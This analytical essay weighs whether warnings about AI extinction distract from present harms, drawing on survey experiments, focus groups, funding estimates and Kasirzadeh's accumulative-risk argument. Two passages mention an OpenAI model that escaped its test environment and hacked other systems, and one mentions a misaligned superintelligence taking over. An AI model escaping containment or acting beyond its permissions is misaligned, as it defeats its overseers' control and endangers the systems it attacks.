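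The argument that talk of extinction distracts from other harms became prominent in 2023. In March, an open letter called for a pause in AI development. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In May, leading AI scientists and company heads declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) answered that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. It argued that signatories who ran AI companies should shut down their data centres if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

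*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, gave two objections to talk of AI doomsday besides distraction. It argued that fear of an all-powerful AI encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that this fear lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Britain's House of Lords took a milder position, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords accepted that catastrophe can't be ruled out, but said that exaggerated fears of it must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks.

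More recent critics often object to all talk of AGI, hopeful or fearful. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* calls AGI an ill-defined idea that distracts from goals researchers and policymakers could reach soon. Hanna and Bender (2025) make a related case in *The Myth of AGI*. Bender also signed the 2023 statement.

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, makes the charge of distraction in the title of a 2025 journal article, "Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". The illusion is the idea of a single, all-powerful machine. He thinks governments should regulate each use of AI separately, according to Georgia Tech's summary of the article. For example, copyright law can deal with companies that copy data from the web, and drug regulators can oversee AI in medicine. He argues that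 AI doesn't act autonomously, that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does something wrong, and that a data centre couldn't maintain itself without people.

Mueller's argument depends on his view of the risk. If he is right, any attention to extinction is wasted, but if the risk is several per cent, as the median AI researcher has estimated, attention to extinction is no more a distraction than attention to nuclear war. Part of his view already looks dated, because by the summer of 2026 campaigners were testing messages about an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems.

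Critics who don't dismiss the risk of extinction need to show that talking about it causes some harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into three steps: hype about AI has increased, warnings about extinction caused the increase, and hype takes attention away from present harms. The second step is doubtful, because ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment in AI and the warnings. The paper accepts that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

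### Three survey experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

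One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

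The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
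| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, the seven results for immediate harm should be negative. Six are positive, though only one of those is clearly more than chance. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. That fall may have been due to chance, since the larger third study found a small rise. But the third study had no British participants, so it didn't fully repeat the second.

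The third study is also large enough to rule out all but small effects. We can calculate from its published figures that, with 95% confidence, the headlines didn't lower any of the three ratings of immediate harm by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. On a scale that stops at 10, they couldn't rate one outcome as a million times worse than another, so the impact ratings don't show that they would reject Parfit's view of extinction.

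The scale also lets people rate every danger a 9, so it doesn't measure the trade-offs that critics worry about, such as which danger a minister with time for only one AI bill would address. The experiments measured opinions straight after a single reading, while the critics are worried about years of news coverage. By 2024, many people in the control group had probably already heard warnings about extinction, so the comparison shows the effect of five more headlines rather than of the whole debate.

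In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically come "at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and treated the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more accurate in saying that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

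### Which harms move people to act

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of these experiments. The closest later work instead studies what makes people do something about AI.

In March 2026, the British research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports how the harms scored on an index of willingness to act. Environmental damage scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest at 14. The top score is exactly 100, so the index is probably relative, and we can't conclude that extinction is a seventh as motivating as environmental damage. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

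Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest some reasons for this: people avoid thinking about their own death, find exponential change hard to grasp, and don't see themselves in a story about the end of humanity.

These results make it less likely that talk of extinction reduces public concern about other harms, but it could still take time away from discussing them. A campaign that uses its only television interview to discuss extinction may miss out on supporters it could have won by talking about power bills, even if no viewer becomes less worried about anything.

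In July and August 2026, the American consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety rules appealed to all four groups. The story began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model's escape, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, but this is some evidence that concerns about present harms and future catastrophe can support each other.

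### Where attention and money go

Public action seems to follow the order in the British trial. According to the entrepreneur's essay, PauseAI's largest protest drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. More than 800 community groups across the United States oppose data centres, mostly because of their effects on water, electricity bills and the landscape.

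Politicians may respond differently from the public. The same essay says that ControlAI, a three-person campaign group, used the risk of extinction to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the White House and Downing Street were discussing existential risk before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. So public indifference to extinction doesn't refute critics who are concerned about what governments discuss. The 2026 review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

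Lawmakers have still acted on some present harms. By the Center for Humane Technology's count, 45 American states have specifically addressed sexually explicit deepfakes. Warnings about extinction didn't prevent these laws, though states might have passed more of them, or stricter ones, without the warnings.

Experts' attention is widely spread too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8% of them, the centralisation of power by 23.5% and disinformation by 22.1%, compared with the 12.5% expected for each area if they had chosen at random. However, a question about the next five years is likely to favour immediate dangers.

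There is less evidence on funding. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, estimate that civic groups working on AI safety, broadly defined to include bias, job losses and extinction, receive less than 0.1% of the world's AI funding. These groups would probably gain far more from a slightly larger share of the total than from taking money from one another.

But if a foundation has a fixed budget for AI safety, any money it spends on preventing extinction can't go toward other harms, so the critics could be right about that budget. To find out, researchers would have to follow particular funders, legislatures and laboratories over time and estimate what they would have done if nobody had warned about extinction. There is very little evidence of this kind.

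### Ordinary harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present harms and existential risk are separate concerns. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could ruin humanity's prospects. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt, as when a misaligned superintelligence takes over. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse it can't recover from. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that the harms of existing AI could worsen other existential risks.

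Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake content has made sensible public debate nearly impossible, criminals can attack essential services through insecure household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people riot and no longer trust any source enough to coordinate a response. AI errors spread through hospitals and communication networks, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

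Modest improvements could matter a lot in such a world. Suppose society can survive a major shock unless at least three of five vital systems are already badly weakened, and each system independently has a 30% chance of being badly weakened. The chance that three or more are weak is then 16%. Fully securing one system would cut that to 8%, and lowering each system's chance from 30% to 20% would cut it to 6%. People who work on disinformation or bank regulation would therefore be reducing existential risk, even if they never thought about it.

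Kasirzadeh discusses the obvious objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse could spread quickly, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from Covid-19 within a few years. If only one collapse in a hundred were permanent, the 16% in the example would become a 0.16% existential risk. The trigger in the story is also not small, since a blackout on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

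Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give equal attention to the decisive and accumulative paths, but the fact that both are possible doesn't by itself justify an equal split. The best way to divide the next million dollars depends on what it would achieve on each path, and the accumulative path is especially hard to predict because so many causes interact. The two may also need different policies. For the decisive path, Kasirzadeh suggests international controls on advanced AI, like those on nuclear weapons. For the accumulative path, the proposal is for separate bodies to each watch one sector and share warnings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

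Not every present harm threatens civilisation. A biased hiring program can ruin someone's career without making a collapse more likely, and Kasirzadeh's account includes only harms that could affect society as a whole. Critics concerned about harms like biased hiring would still have to compete for attention with people warning about extinction.

Under the accumulative hypothesis, mass unemployment and extreme inequality could help bring about a permanent collapse. If so, people who put extinction first have a strong reason to study wages and ownership. But a model that leaves out extinction is safe to use only for policies that barely affect the risk of it, and on Kasirzadeh's view, even unemployment insurance might affect that risk.
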